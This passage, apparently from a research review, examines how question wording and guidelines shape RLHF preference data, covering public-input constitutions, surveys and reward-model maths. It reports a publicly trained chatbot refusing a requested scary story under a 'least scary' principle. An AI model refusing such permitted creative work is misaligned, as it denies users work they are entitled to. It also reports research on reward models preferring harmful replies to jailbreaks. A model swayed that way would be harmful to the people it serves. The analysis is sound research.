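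However detailed a guideline is, annotators will meet cases it does not decide. Buyl and colleagues call the resulting freedom *alignment discretion* and tried to measure it in two datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier public-input process, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judge which of two replies better followed each one. GPT-4o could also say that a principle favoured neither. Each pair of replies then falls into one of these groups:

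- *consensus*, where at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other
- *conflict*, where some principles favour one reply and some the other
- *indifference*, where no principle favours either

In about 15% to 20% of pairs, principles conflicted and annotators had to decide which should take priority. No principle took priority every time, but Anthropic's annotators usually favoured principles against racism, cruelty and conspiracy theories, and seldom "be helpful" or "protect free speech", as one would expect when the question was about harm.

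When the principles reach a consensus on which reply is better, annotators should have no discretion, yet the human labels went against the consensus in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Anthropic's annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and a single principle is enough for a consensus. If GPT-4o finds one reply slightly more obedient and is neutral on the other twenty principles, an annotator's choice of the less obedient reply counts as arbitrary.

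GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When Buyl and colleagues asked other models simply which reply was better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of Anthropic's pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o did so in under 1%, but the consensus was based on its own reading of the principles. Part of the human figure may therefore reflect GPT-4o's reading rather than careless annotation.

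PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety, so the criteria can also be compared. Buyl and colleagues derived a ranking of the principles from each set of labels, without any annotator having to rank them. The overall preference ranking put 25.6% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% in the opposite order to the safety ranking. The criterion in the question therefore changed which principles the labels favoured.

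Adding principles may not reduce discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that a longer list leaves fewer pairs undecided but is likely to create more conflicts. Removing controversial principles has the opposite effect. A priority rule can settle conflicts, but only as far as annotators agree on what it means. OpenAI's rule for its final evaluations depended on whether one output was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", so annotators still had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant.

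### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely examine the annotation guidelines or task layouts used for current systems. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public documents, paying particular attention to how developers select and instruct annotators. They argue that RLHF filters out or merges annotators' disagreements, so the training signal does not represent the range of people's views. They conclude that developers disclose too little for anyone to assess whether a released system serves people with different values.

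Chalkidis describes the gaps in more detail, using public documents about six model families from five companies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI described how it recruited and screened about 40 annotators and linked to their final guidelines. For GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, Chalkidis found no further information about how annotators were chosen or prepared, and nothing about which goal should take priority when goals conflict. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 describe the kinds of work annotators do but include little about their instructions. Google reported "a particular focus on safety" for its first Gemini models without explaining whether or how annotators should apply it.

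Companies that publish no annotation guidelines may well have long manuals that they keep private. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists "highly detailed data instructions" among the things developers need to get the most from human data. Without the manuals, outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot's habit of recommending therapy, for example, came from annotators' own preferences or from their instructions. Coyne warns that this can also obscure who is responsible. A company may present its data as the judgement of independent people while choosing annotators who agree with it and correcting those who don't. The public may then blame the annotators for decisions that were largely the company's.

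## Public votes and surveys on how AI should behave

Companies publish little about their annotation guidelines, but they have described several public-input processes in detail, so outsiders can trace a phrase from the ballot to the trained model. The best-documented process is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. They asked about a thousand Americans for rules, made a constitution from the answers and trained a chatbot on it. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot in the same way on a constitution written by Anthropic. The paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and lists many of the wordings.

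### From 21 seeds to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the organisers asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large consultations, to vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

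The organisers wrote the first 21 statements themselves, because participants in pilots without such *seed statements* had often got confused and made irrelevant proposals. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. The organisers marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including one about putting the needs of marginalised communities first.

Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, since people eventually voted on 275 statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Yet nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with other statements. Anthropic's principle to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive" became the seed "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". That seed won enough votes to enter the public constitution, where it was changed back to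 the exact wording of Anthropic's principle. This does not prove that the seeds changed the result, because participants might have proposed the same rule unprompted. At most one of the eight controversial seeds recognisably matches a final principle.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. They also cut proposals such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution cannot give a model that ability.

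To choose among the 275, the organisers used a score called *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, then multiplied the groups' agreement rates:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, which makes it harder for a majority to impose a rule that a minority rejects. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45, while one with 70% in both scores 0.49, although average agreement is the same if the groups are equally large. The score also penalises uncertainty. If 80% of each group agree with a statement and the rest pass, it scores 0.64, although nobody objects to it. If 86% of each group agree and 14% disagree, it scores 0.74.

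The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded the results as 75 principles. The table gives an example from each stage where the organisers or moderators chose the words.

| Step | Before | After | Did participants vote on the new wording? |
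|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | "least threatening or aggressive" | "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" | Yes |
| Moderation | "Never sexually harass" | "The AI should never sexually harass users" | Yes |
| Merging | Two statements, one asking for an AI that is "easily understandable" and the other for "clear and concise answers" | A single statement asking for both | No |
| Template | "AI should be respectful" | "Choose the response that is most respectful" | No |

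Merging statements kept an idea from counting several times because several people had submitted it. But someone who agreed with two statements separately might not accept them combined if they conflict. For example, an explanation of mortgages that anyone can understand may take a page, and a concise one may depend on jargon. Merging could also make a tentative suggestion firmer. One participant proposed a warning "perhaps to always do outside research", and the resulting principle favours the response that "most encourages" users to look elsewhere.

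The organisers needed the template because the training method uses instructions for comparing two replies. They tried to change as little as possible, but the template turned rules about conduct into comparisons between replies, and sometimes into comparisons of how the replies might appear. The rule that the AI should never sexually harass users became a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". A frank answer about sexual health is not harassment, but the judging model might still mark it down because some users could view it as harassment.

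Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the publicly trained chatbot whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and added that more data made it smarter. The other chatbot said that new information did not change what it knew. Huang and colleagues cite this as an example of each model following its constitution. The participants who supported the idea presumably wanted an AI that learns, but the principle rewards replies that give the impression of learning.

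### The rule against scary replies

Principle 52 of the public constitution is "Choose the response that is least scary." The original statement was presumably something like "The AI should not be scary", and people who agreed may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens its users. If the groups agreed equally often, the statement needed about 85% agreement in each group to reach the cut-off.

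The researchers then asked both chatbots for "a very scary story about death". The one trained on Anthropic's constitution began a story about a girl called Sarah, home alone at night, who hears a strange noise downstairs. The one trained on the public's constitution apologised and declined, saying it did not feel comfortable with graphic depictions of death or violence. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to principle 52, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's constitution.

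The template could have caused this. A person can think that a chatbot should not be scary and still expect it to tell a ghost story on request. "Least scary" makes no exception for such requests, and a refusal is less scary than any ghost story. In Anthropic's original method, the software draws one principle at random for each comparison, so a model judging by "least scary" does not weigh it against "as helpful to the user as possible". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to trade off conflicting principles.

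Still, this is one answer to one prompt, and two members of the team had written prompts to bring out differences between the models. The models' training differed only in the constitution, but the constitutions differed in dozens of ways. Other public principles, such as those against violence and in favour of good mental health, could also have contributed to the refusal. To isolate the phrase's effect, researchers could train another model on the public constitution with principle 52 removed, or with an exception for users who ask to be frightened.

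The participants' wording has since spread to later work. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) lists training principles that closely match the public constitution but begin "Generate responses that". The 2023 instruction was to choose the response that is "least nasty and least leads a person on", and the 2026 version is to generate responses that are "not nasty and least leads a person on". The new wording makes the rule against nastiness absolute but keeps "least" in the second half, although there are no longer other responses to compare.

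### Acquiescence and the consensus score

The median score of the 275 statements was 0.70, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. But agreeing or disagreeing with statements is the format most exposed to acquiescence. The screening may have added to the problem. To qualify, people had to tick generative AI both in a list of topics they had recently discussed and in a list of news they had read, so someone who ticked every box would get through. However, the pilots had produced more junk submissions without this screening.

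Suppose 82% of each group truly support a statement. Its score should be 0.82², or 0.67, which is below the cut-off. If a fifth of each group agree with any statement, observed agreement is 85.6% under the earlier model of acquiescence. The score rises to 0.856², or 0.73, and the statement enters the constitution.

The same model can correct the median. If the groups agree equally often, a score of 0.70 means about 84% agreement in each group. If 5% of people agree with anything, the corrected score is 0.69. If 20% do, it is 0.63, which still means about 80% support in both groups.

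The lowest score was 0.04, so this kind of acquiescence is unlikely to have exceeded 20%. If a share *a* of each group agreed with everything, they also agreed with the least popular statement, and its score could not be lower than *a*². This limit is rough, because few people may have voted on that statement. It also doesn't cover people who agree with anything plausible but reject statements such as "AI should be an ordained minister", which failed. On this evidence, acquiescence probably exaggerated the consensus but did not create it.

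Acquiescence may have had even less influence on which statements won, because the organisers selected them by rank, and uniform acquiescence raises every score but hardly changes their order. A fixed threshold of 0.70 would have let in extra statements, but the organisers chose a fixed number of ideas, so a statement could enter only by displacing another.

The order of the statements can change slightly when the groups differ. Suppose that everyone in one group and 65% of the other support statement X, while 81% of each group support statement Y. Multiplying the two groups' rates puts Y ahead, by 0.656 to 0.650. If a fifth of each group agree with every statement regardless of what it says, X moves ahead, by 0.720 to 0.719. Only statements that were almost tied would change places in this way.

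Chance probably mattered more. Surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average. If those votes were split evenly between the groups, a score near the cut-off has a standard error of about 0.05. Many statements just above the cut-off could therefore have fallen below it with a different thousand participants, and vice versa.

Selection by rank offers much less protection if acquiescence differs between rules. Suppose that 84% of each group support a specific rule and 5% of people agree with it automatically. It scores 0.719 and narrowly misses the cut-off. A vaguer rule has 80% support, but 30% agree with it automatically because it sounds harmless. It scores 0.74 and is selected. Without acquiescence, the vaguer rule would score 0.64 and the specific rule 0.71.

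Nobody has shown that this happened, but the public constitution does contain some very vague principles, including three that favour the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". The judging model could choose almost any response under these principles, depending on how it interprets them.

### Agreement on words and agreement on behaviour

People may also sincerely agree with a vague statement but interpret it differently, as annotators can with "helpful". Correcting for acquiescence would not reveal this, because they all hold a real opinion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and write that examples of model behaviour could have helped participants see what a principle would mean in practice.

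In *Computing consensus*, the anthropologist Connor (2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that Polis replaces consensus reached through discussion with a pattern that software finds in votes, and that the results are "illusions of consensus". The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his group had stopped using Polis after one trial. The software had identified consensus among statements that were unrelated in substance, and he thought that real consensus required people to talk. Connor relies mainly on media coverage and the developers' public remarks, so the evidence concerns what "consensus" should mean more than how participants interpret statements. An AI developer who only wants to know which rules few people would reject may not need people to discuss those rules first.

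Two seed statements offer a partial check on whether participants agreed too easily. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got into the constitution, because the opinion groups disagreed about them. Participants inclined to approve of everything would have accepted both, so the result suggests that many were paying attention. Most of the adopted principles don't specify what the AI would have to give up, and the result also suggests that consensus was harder to reach on statements that did.

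### "Should", "trust" and four failed drafts

Organisers can also write all the options themselves and ask people to rate them. In March 2023 Eric Landgrebe, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn published a survey of 1,000 Americans about the values that should guide AI systems smarter than people, which the forum post *Aligned with who* summarises. They described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot that could work as someone's colleague. For each, people considered five possible instructions:

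- do whatever the company that made the AI wants
- ask a wide range of people what they prefer
- follow the values of the people using it
- do what those people would do if they had a very long time to think
- consider many outcomes and take the action that the AI believes is best for society

One version of the survey asked what the instructions should be, and the other asked how much people would trust an AI with those instructions. The option about the best outcome for society did best overall. The option about the company's wishes did very badly, especially in the version about trust. Following users' values was popular for the assistant but much less so for the government adviser.

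The gap between "should" and "trust" may not be a distortion, since someone might think that a company is entitled to decide how its own product behaves and still not trust the product. The wording of the options is a bigger worry. "Whatever the company wants" suggests a whim, while "the best societal outcome" assumes that the result is good. The description of the AI as "extremely wise and powerful" and "neither good nor evil" also removes some obvious reasons to doubt its judgement. People liked the idea as described, but it might have been less popular if the option had said "whatever the AI thinks is best for society".

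The researchers took more care to check that people understood the survey. In trial runs, they asked people for examples of things that the AI could and could not do. The answers in the first four runs showed that people had misunderstood what kind of AI the survey was about, so the researchers kept rewriting the text and ran the full survey only after the fifth. Without this check, they could have collected a thousand clear answers about the wrong kind of AI. Asking people whether they had understood would probably not have revealed the problem.

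In an earlier survey, some of the same researchers had found broad support for settling moral disagreements through procedures such as democracy or debate. Their follow-up, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment target* (Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, 2022), tested whether wording affected such answers by randomly assigning people to different versions of the questions.

| Change to the question | Effect on support |
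|---|---|
| Listing disagreement before agreement | Little or none |
| Asking how good the result is instead of whether people agree | Little or none |
| Reminding people to answer truthfully | Little or none |
| Saying that the procedure reaches the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion | Lower |
| Saying that the decision-makers have different political or moral views | Lower |
| Reminding people that the decision-makers have flaws | Lower |

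In the second row, replacing the agreement scale with one about quality made no large difference to support for the procedures. This suggests that the support did not come mainly from acquiescence, the tendency to agree, although people may also tend to call things good.

Most of the changes that lowered support changed the facts, so a consistent person could have good reason to answer differently. For example, someone who likes democracy may like it less when it bans something they value. The reminder that people have flaws is closer to a pure wording effect, because it only brings to mind something everyone already knows. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn et al., 2022), a workshop paper on the same research, reports that people remained favourable even when the procedure went against them on abortion.

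The largest drop came when the researchers replaced wise and well-meaning future humans with AIs. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe consider this the only difference between the two scenarios, so they conclude that people trust human decision-makers much more. But in the human version, *everyone* in the future society is wise and has their physical needs met, while in the AI version, all the decision-makers are AIs and the humans aren't described at all. Some people may have objected to losing their say, and might have objected equally to rule by a few wise humans. The comparison also used respondents from two different surveys instead of random halves of one sample.

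### Rankings that became rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study meant to compare the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four replies, and ranked the replies by their own preference. They also explained their choices, rated criteria that OpenAI had written and could add their own. They did not read the Model Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them to agree with rules.

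OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the document. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could apply differently. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than the document.

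OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, which was automated, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and checked whether the ranking model agreed with participants more often with it. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, then had a language model check them against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. After internal reviews, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others.

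Participants in this study had no statement to agree with, so acquiescence could affect their rankings very little. But other people's wording mattered later. Anthropic's organisers reworded rules that the public had voted on, whereas in OpenAI's process the public judged examples and a researcher or a language model wrote the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant.

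Participants also judged each prompt in isolation. OpenAI points out that they did not necessarily consider wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. A person might prefer a persuasive political message for their own use without wanting a chatbot to write millions of them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) tries to separate such judgements. Its survey asked 51 people which of two constitutions they preferred personally and, separately, which they preferred for governing AI behaviour for the US population.

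### Rewriting the public's criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria from OpenAI's study as a dataset. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to +10, where a plus meant "do this", a minus meant "avoid this" and the size of the number showed how much they cared. Negatively worded criteria can be confusing to rate on this scale, because a minus rating creates a double negative. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion reads "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country" and has a negative rating. Under the instructions, this means that the reply should avoid leaving out Senegal, but some people may have used the minus sign to repeat the "not".

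Language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Language models and human reviewers also produced a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four criteria per prompt, by rewriting every criterion to have a positive weight and then merging those with similar meanings. Some criteria were simply reversed. For example, the negatively rated "The model hints that those less-well off are lazy" became an instruction not to imply this.

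Other criteria changed more between the longer and shorter versions of the dataset. In one prompt, a manager asks how to legally avoid hiring women, on the grounds that they are too emotional to lead. In the longer version, the reply should avoid "endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes", while in the shorter version it should "challenge" them. A reply that only explains discrimination law could meet the first criterion but not the second. The stronger verb may reflect other criteria for the same prompt, one of which was to give examples of successful women in leadership, but no participant had rated the criterion in its new wording.

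Hitzig and colleagues tested the longer and shorter versions with 982 people, who ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The two versions performed almost equally well and agreed on the order of about 90% of pairs, so the rewriting reduced predictive accuracy only slightly in this test. But the test compared whole replies, so it could easily miss the effect of a changed verb that mattered for only a few prompts.

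### Newer processes in 2026

Public statements may now be harder to trace into a constitution than they were in 2023. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes Anthropic's earlier constitution as a concise list of principles and its 2026 one as an extended explanation of why its model should behave in certain ways. Anyone adding a popular rule would now have to work it into an argument, which leaves more room to change its meaning than the earlier wording, "Choose the response that", did. Anthropic still surveys the public on a large scale, but not always about rules. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears. It found that 64% feared job losses from AI, but this doesn't show how a chatbot should behave.

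*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that people keep drafting, testing and revising a constitution, and label each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. They could then mark a provision as contested if its support depends on its wording, instead of presenting it as a firm public demand. The evidence so far comes from simulations of how well the process withstands sabotage, not from a trial with the public.

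*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest experiment, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. Another AI drafts a policy after each round. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

The researchers began with simulated people, whose agents wrote rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the resulting statements. Language models may be more agreeable than people, so this result is weak evidence about the public. Because there was almost no disagreement to study, the researchers then had the agents divide an entire budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.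 The agents could not support everything, because more money for one priority meant less for another.

The researchers also used the budgets to measure influence. They scored the similarity between a person's preferred budget and the group's final one by adding up the differences, halving the total and subtracting the result from 100. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

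In 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers randomly varied how each simulated person instructed their agent. The final budget was closer to that person's preference when they told the agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them accurately. Telling the agent to be more or less analytical had no significant effect. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, or if they were based on one particular language model of the five tested.

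When participants write instructions for an agent, part of the wording problem moves from the organisers to the participants. Two people who want the same budget could have unequal influence because one tells the agent to be brief and polite while the other tells it to argue at length. A person who writes instructions badly would lose influence even if every question were well worded. The result comes from simulated people, however, and organisers could reduce the effect by limiting message length.

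The researchers then had 746 real people try three processes: joining the discussion alongside AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part in person. Being represented by an agent still closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. These ratings show how people felt about the process, and people could give them without knowing whether different instructions would have led to a different budget.

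## Which wording effects survive training

Only some wording effects in people's answers reach the trained model. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, shows which ones cancel out.

### Shifts, stretches and new weights

Let r(A) and r(B) be the reward model's scores for two replies to the same prompt. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between them:

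P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In training, an algorithm finds the scores that make people's choices most likely. If A won 73% of many comparisons, the fitted gap will be about 1.

Suppose that annotators judge replies by helpfulness and caution, and that each quality has a weight:

score = (weight₁ × helpfulness) + (weight₂ × caution)

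Liu, Shi and Sun use this kind of weighted sum in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although their features come from inside a language model. In this invented example, reply A has 2 points for helpfulness and 0 for caution, while reply B has 1 and 2. The original question gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 0.2. The table shows what happens if a new wording changes the scores in different ways.

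| Effect of the new wording | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Adds 3 to every score | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Doubles every score | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Changes both weights to 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |

A wording that raises annotators' scores for every reply by the same amount does not affect a direct comparison, because that amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt, provided that both replies to a prompt receive it. It would not cancel if annotators rated the two replies under different wordings.

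Doubling the scores keeps the replies in the same order but makes the preferences between them look stronger. When developers record only which reply won, they infer the strength of a preference from how consistently annotators choose the same reply. A clearer question that prevents careless mistakes would therefore spread the scores further apart, and a confusing one would bring them closer together.

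Only the change in weights reverses the order. Reply A scores one point higher on helpfulness and two points lower on caution, so it leads only when helpfulness has more than twice the weight of caution. "Which reply is more helpful?" and "Which reply should an assistant give?" could plausibly produce weights on opposite sides of that threshold, though nobody has measured them.

Collecting more labels does not correct a reversal. Suppose the developer wants the original weights but asks a question that produces the new ones. With 11 labels on this pair, the majority will by luck favour A about 16% of the time. With 101 labels, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Testing the reward model on labels kept out of training would not reveal the problem, because those labels answer the same question.

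### Labels with a cut-off

A constant shift does matter when developers compare scores with a fixed standard instead of with each other. Suppose annotators rate the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 100, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, and anything over 50 counts as harmful. About 25% of replies would be labelled harmful. A wording that adds 6 points to every score keeps the replies in the same order but raises that share to 39%, so a filter trained on the second set of labels will block more replies.

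Yes/no questions contain a cut-off too, because each annotator has to decide how much harm is enough for a "yes". The experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues may be an example, since people applied a lower cut-off when asked whether a feature was present than when asked whether a rule was broken. The researchers varied the share of annotators who had to report a violation before an item counted as one, and the gap between the two questions persisted across the plausible range.

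A developer can correct a constant shift of known size by moving the cut-off. The gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found was larger for items whose facts people disputed, so no single cut-off could fully correct it. In a preliminary analysis, classifiers trained on the two kinds of label also differed slightly more in how often they reported violations for comments that mentioned women (14.6 points) than for comments that mentioned men (13.5 points).

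### Mixing answers to different questions

Developers may not collect all their data under one wording. According to Lambert, preference data arrives in weekly batches, and a typical contract might last six weeks, with the first few weeks used partly for calibration. A developer might well reword the question in that time and then train on all the data.

If half the comparisons of A and B come from the original question and half from the version with equal weights, A will win 50% of them. The reward model will score the two replies equally, which is wrong under both wordings. If 70% of the comparisons come from the original question, A will win 56%. The result then depends on how many labels the developer happened to buy before rewording the question.

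*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Question wording is hidden context if the developer merges the batches without recording which wording each one used. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common.

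Under Borda count, one reply can score above another that beats it in most direct comparisons. Suppose 60% of the data come from a question under which everyone ranks three replies A, B, C, and 40% from a question under which everyone ranks them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, an average of 60%. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, an average of 70%, so the reward model will score B above A. Without C in the data, A would have the higher score.

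B may be a reasonable compromise here, but the developer did not choose the rule that selected it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always correctly rank the replies by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

They then used the helpfulness and red-teaming data from Bai and colleagues to test the effect of mixing. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the red-teaming data, and one on both. They tested each model on pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

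| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that merging the two objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The two parts of the data differed in their prompts as well as their questions, so wording alone may not explain the result.

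A modified reward model that learns a range of scores for each reply could detect that the data mixed answers to different questions, even without a record of which question each annotator had answered. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In another version, judging replies by the bottom of their score range reduced the share of harmful replies the model preferred from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

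### Experiments that followed the question into the model

The most direct test would randomly assign annotators to one of two wordings of a question about chatbot replies, train a chatbot on each set of answers and compare how the chatbots behave. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The driving study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues comes closest. They divided the answers to each question into training sets of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each set and worked out the best way to drive according to that function. They scored the driving by the game's real rules, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. They called any score above 0.9 near-optimal.

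Both reworded questions improved the driving in the game without tunnels. In the game with tunnels, the question about which path people would "prefer to start with" also improved it, but the one about "better decision-making" helped only with larger training sets.

The effects on driving did not closely follow those on people's answers. Without tunnels, asking about decision-making improved the driving although it had not significantly changed the answers. When the researchers trained people to judge by partial return, the answers fitted the algorithm's assumption much better, but the resulting driving was comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out the reward function from such answers. A developer who checks only whether a new question changes the answers could therefore misjudge its effect on the model.

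In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared more wordings but used an AI annotator. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, scored the same kinds of replies from 0 to 9 under six prompts. The researchers then trained a smaller model on each set of scores by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot from comparisons without a separate reward model.

The chatbot averaged 34.0 points on five benchmarks before this training and between 40.3 and 43.5 afterwards, depending on the prompt. The best prompt asked only for a score for one reply at a time. A basic prompt that showed two replies led to 41.5. Adding general guidelines to that basic prompt lowered the result by 0.2 points, while asking for explanations raised it by 0.3. The most elaborate prompt, which asked for explanations and gave detailed guidelines for each task, led to a result 1.1 points lower than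 the basic prompt's.

He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work best. Their results also suggest that adding instructions matters little for general ability, since every version achieved most of the improvement. But the benchmarks mainly test skills such as coding, mathematics and following instructions, so a chatbot could become much more cautious, or much more willing to flatter, without scoring lower.

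Two projects compared one combined question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the combined question. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on the separate answers were significantly safer. However, the researchers also used a different training method for the separate answers, which handles safety separately from helpfulness, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

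Other researchers have trained models on labels from different task layouts, or on ratings and rankings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), for instance, describes early experiments in which Bradley–Terry reward models performed worse when trained on preferences calculated from ratings than on preferences collected for that purpose. These studies all changed the form of the task more than its wording.

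### Why an effect might disappear

Wording matters less when one reply is clearly better. In the example with helpfulness and caution, changing the weights moved the gap from 0.6 to −0.6 and A's share of wins from 65% to 35%. If A is also correct and B is wrong, and this adds 4 points to the gap under either wording, the same change moves the gap from 4.6 to 3.4, but A's share falls only from 99% to 97%.

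A large pool of data can also help if it contains many wordings that push answers in different directions. If 20 wordings each move a gap by about 0.6 points in a random direction, their average typically moves it by only about 0.13.

Research on the stages of training provides the strongest evidence that wording effects might disappear. Before learning from preferences, a chatbot usually goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate example replies. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' positions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, through both stages. In one model, fine-tuning raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of that stage. Later training on two popular preference datasets did little to change the positions set by fine-tuning.

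Some of the effects that Bhatia and colleagues measured were too large to call "little". On climate change, one method of preference training raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points, and PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, raised it by 20. Other changes were much smaller, which they plausibly attribute to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected replies mostly took similar positions and differed in style, such as length and tone.

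If so, a question that makes annotators care more about a value may have little effect, because few pairs offer a choice between values. Many pairs do differ in thoroughness or politeness, so a question that makes annotators care more about those qualities could have a larger effect.

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of paired replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting replies were marked as preferred, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO barely changed it, probably because PPO includes a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model's positions changed more.

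Even if fine-tuning sets most of a chatbot's values, wording could still affect them, because people who write example replies also follow instructions. Other example replies come from existing chatbots. In one of the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the replies came from GPT-3.5. Any wording effect in the feedback that shaped GPT-3.5 could have passed to the new model through those replies.

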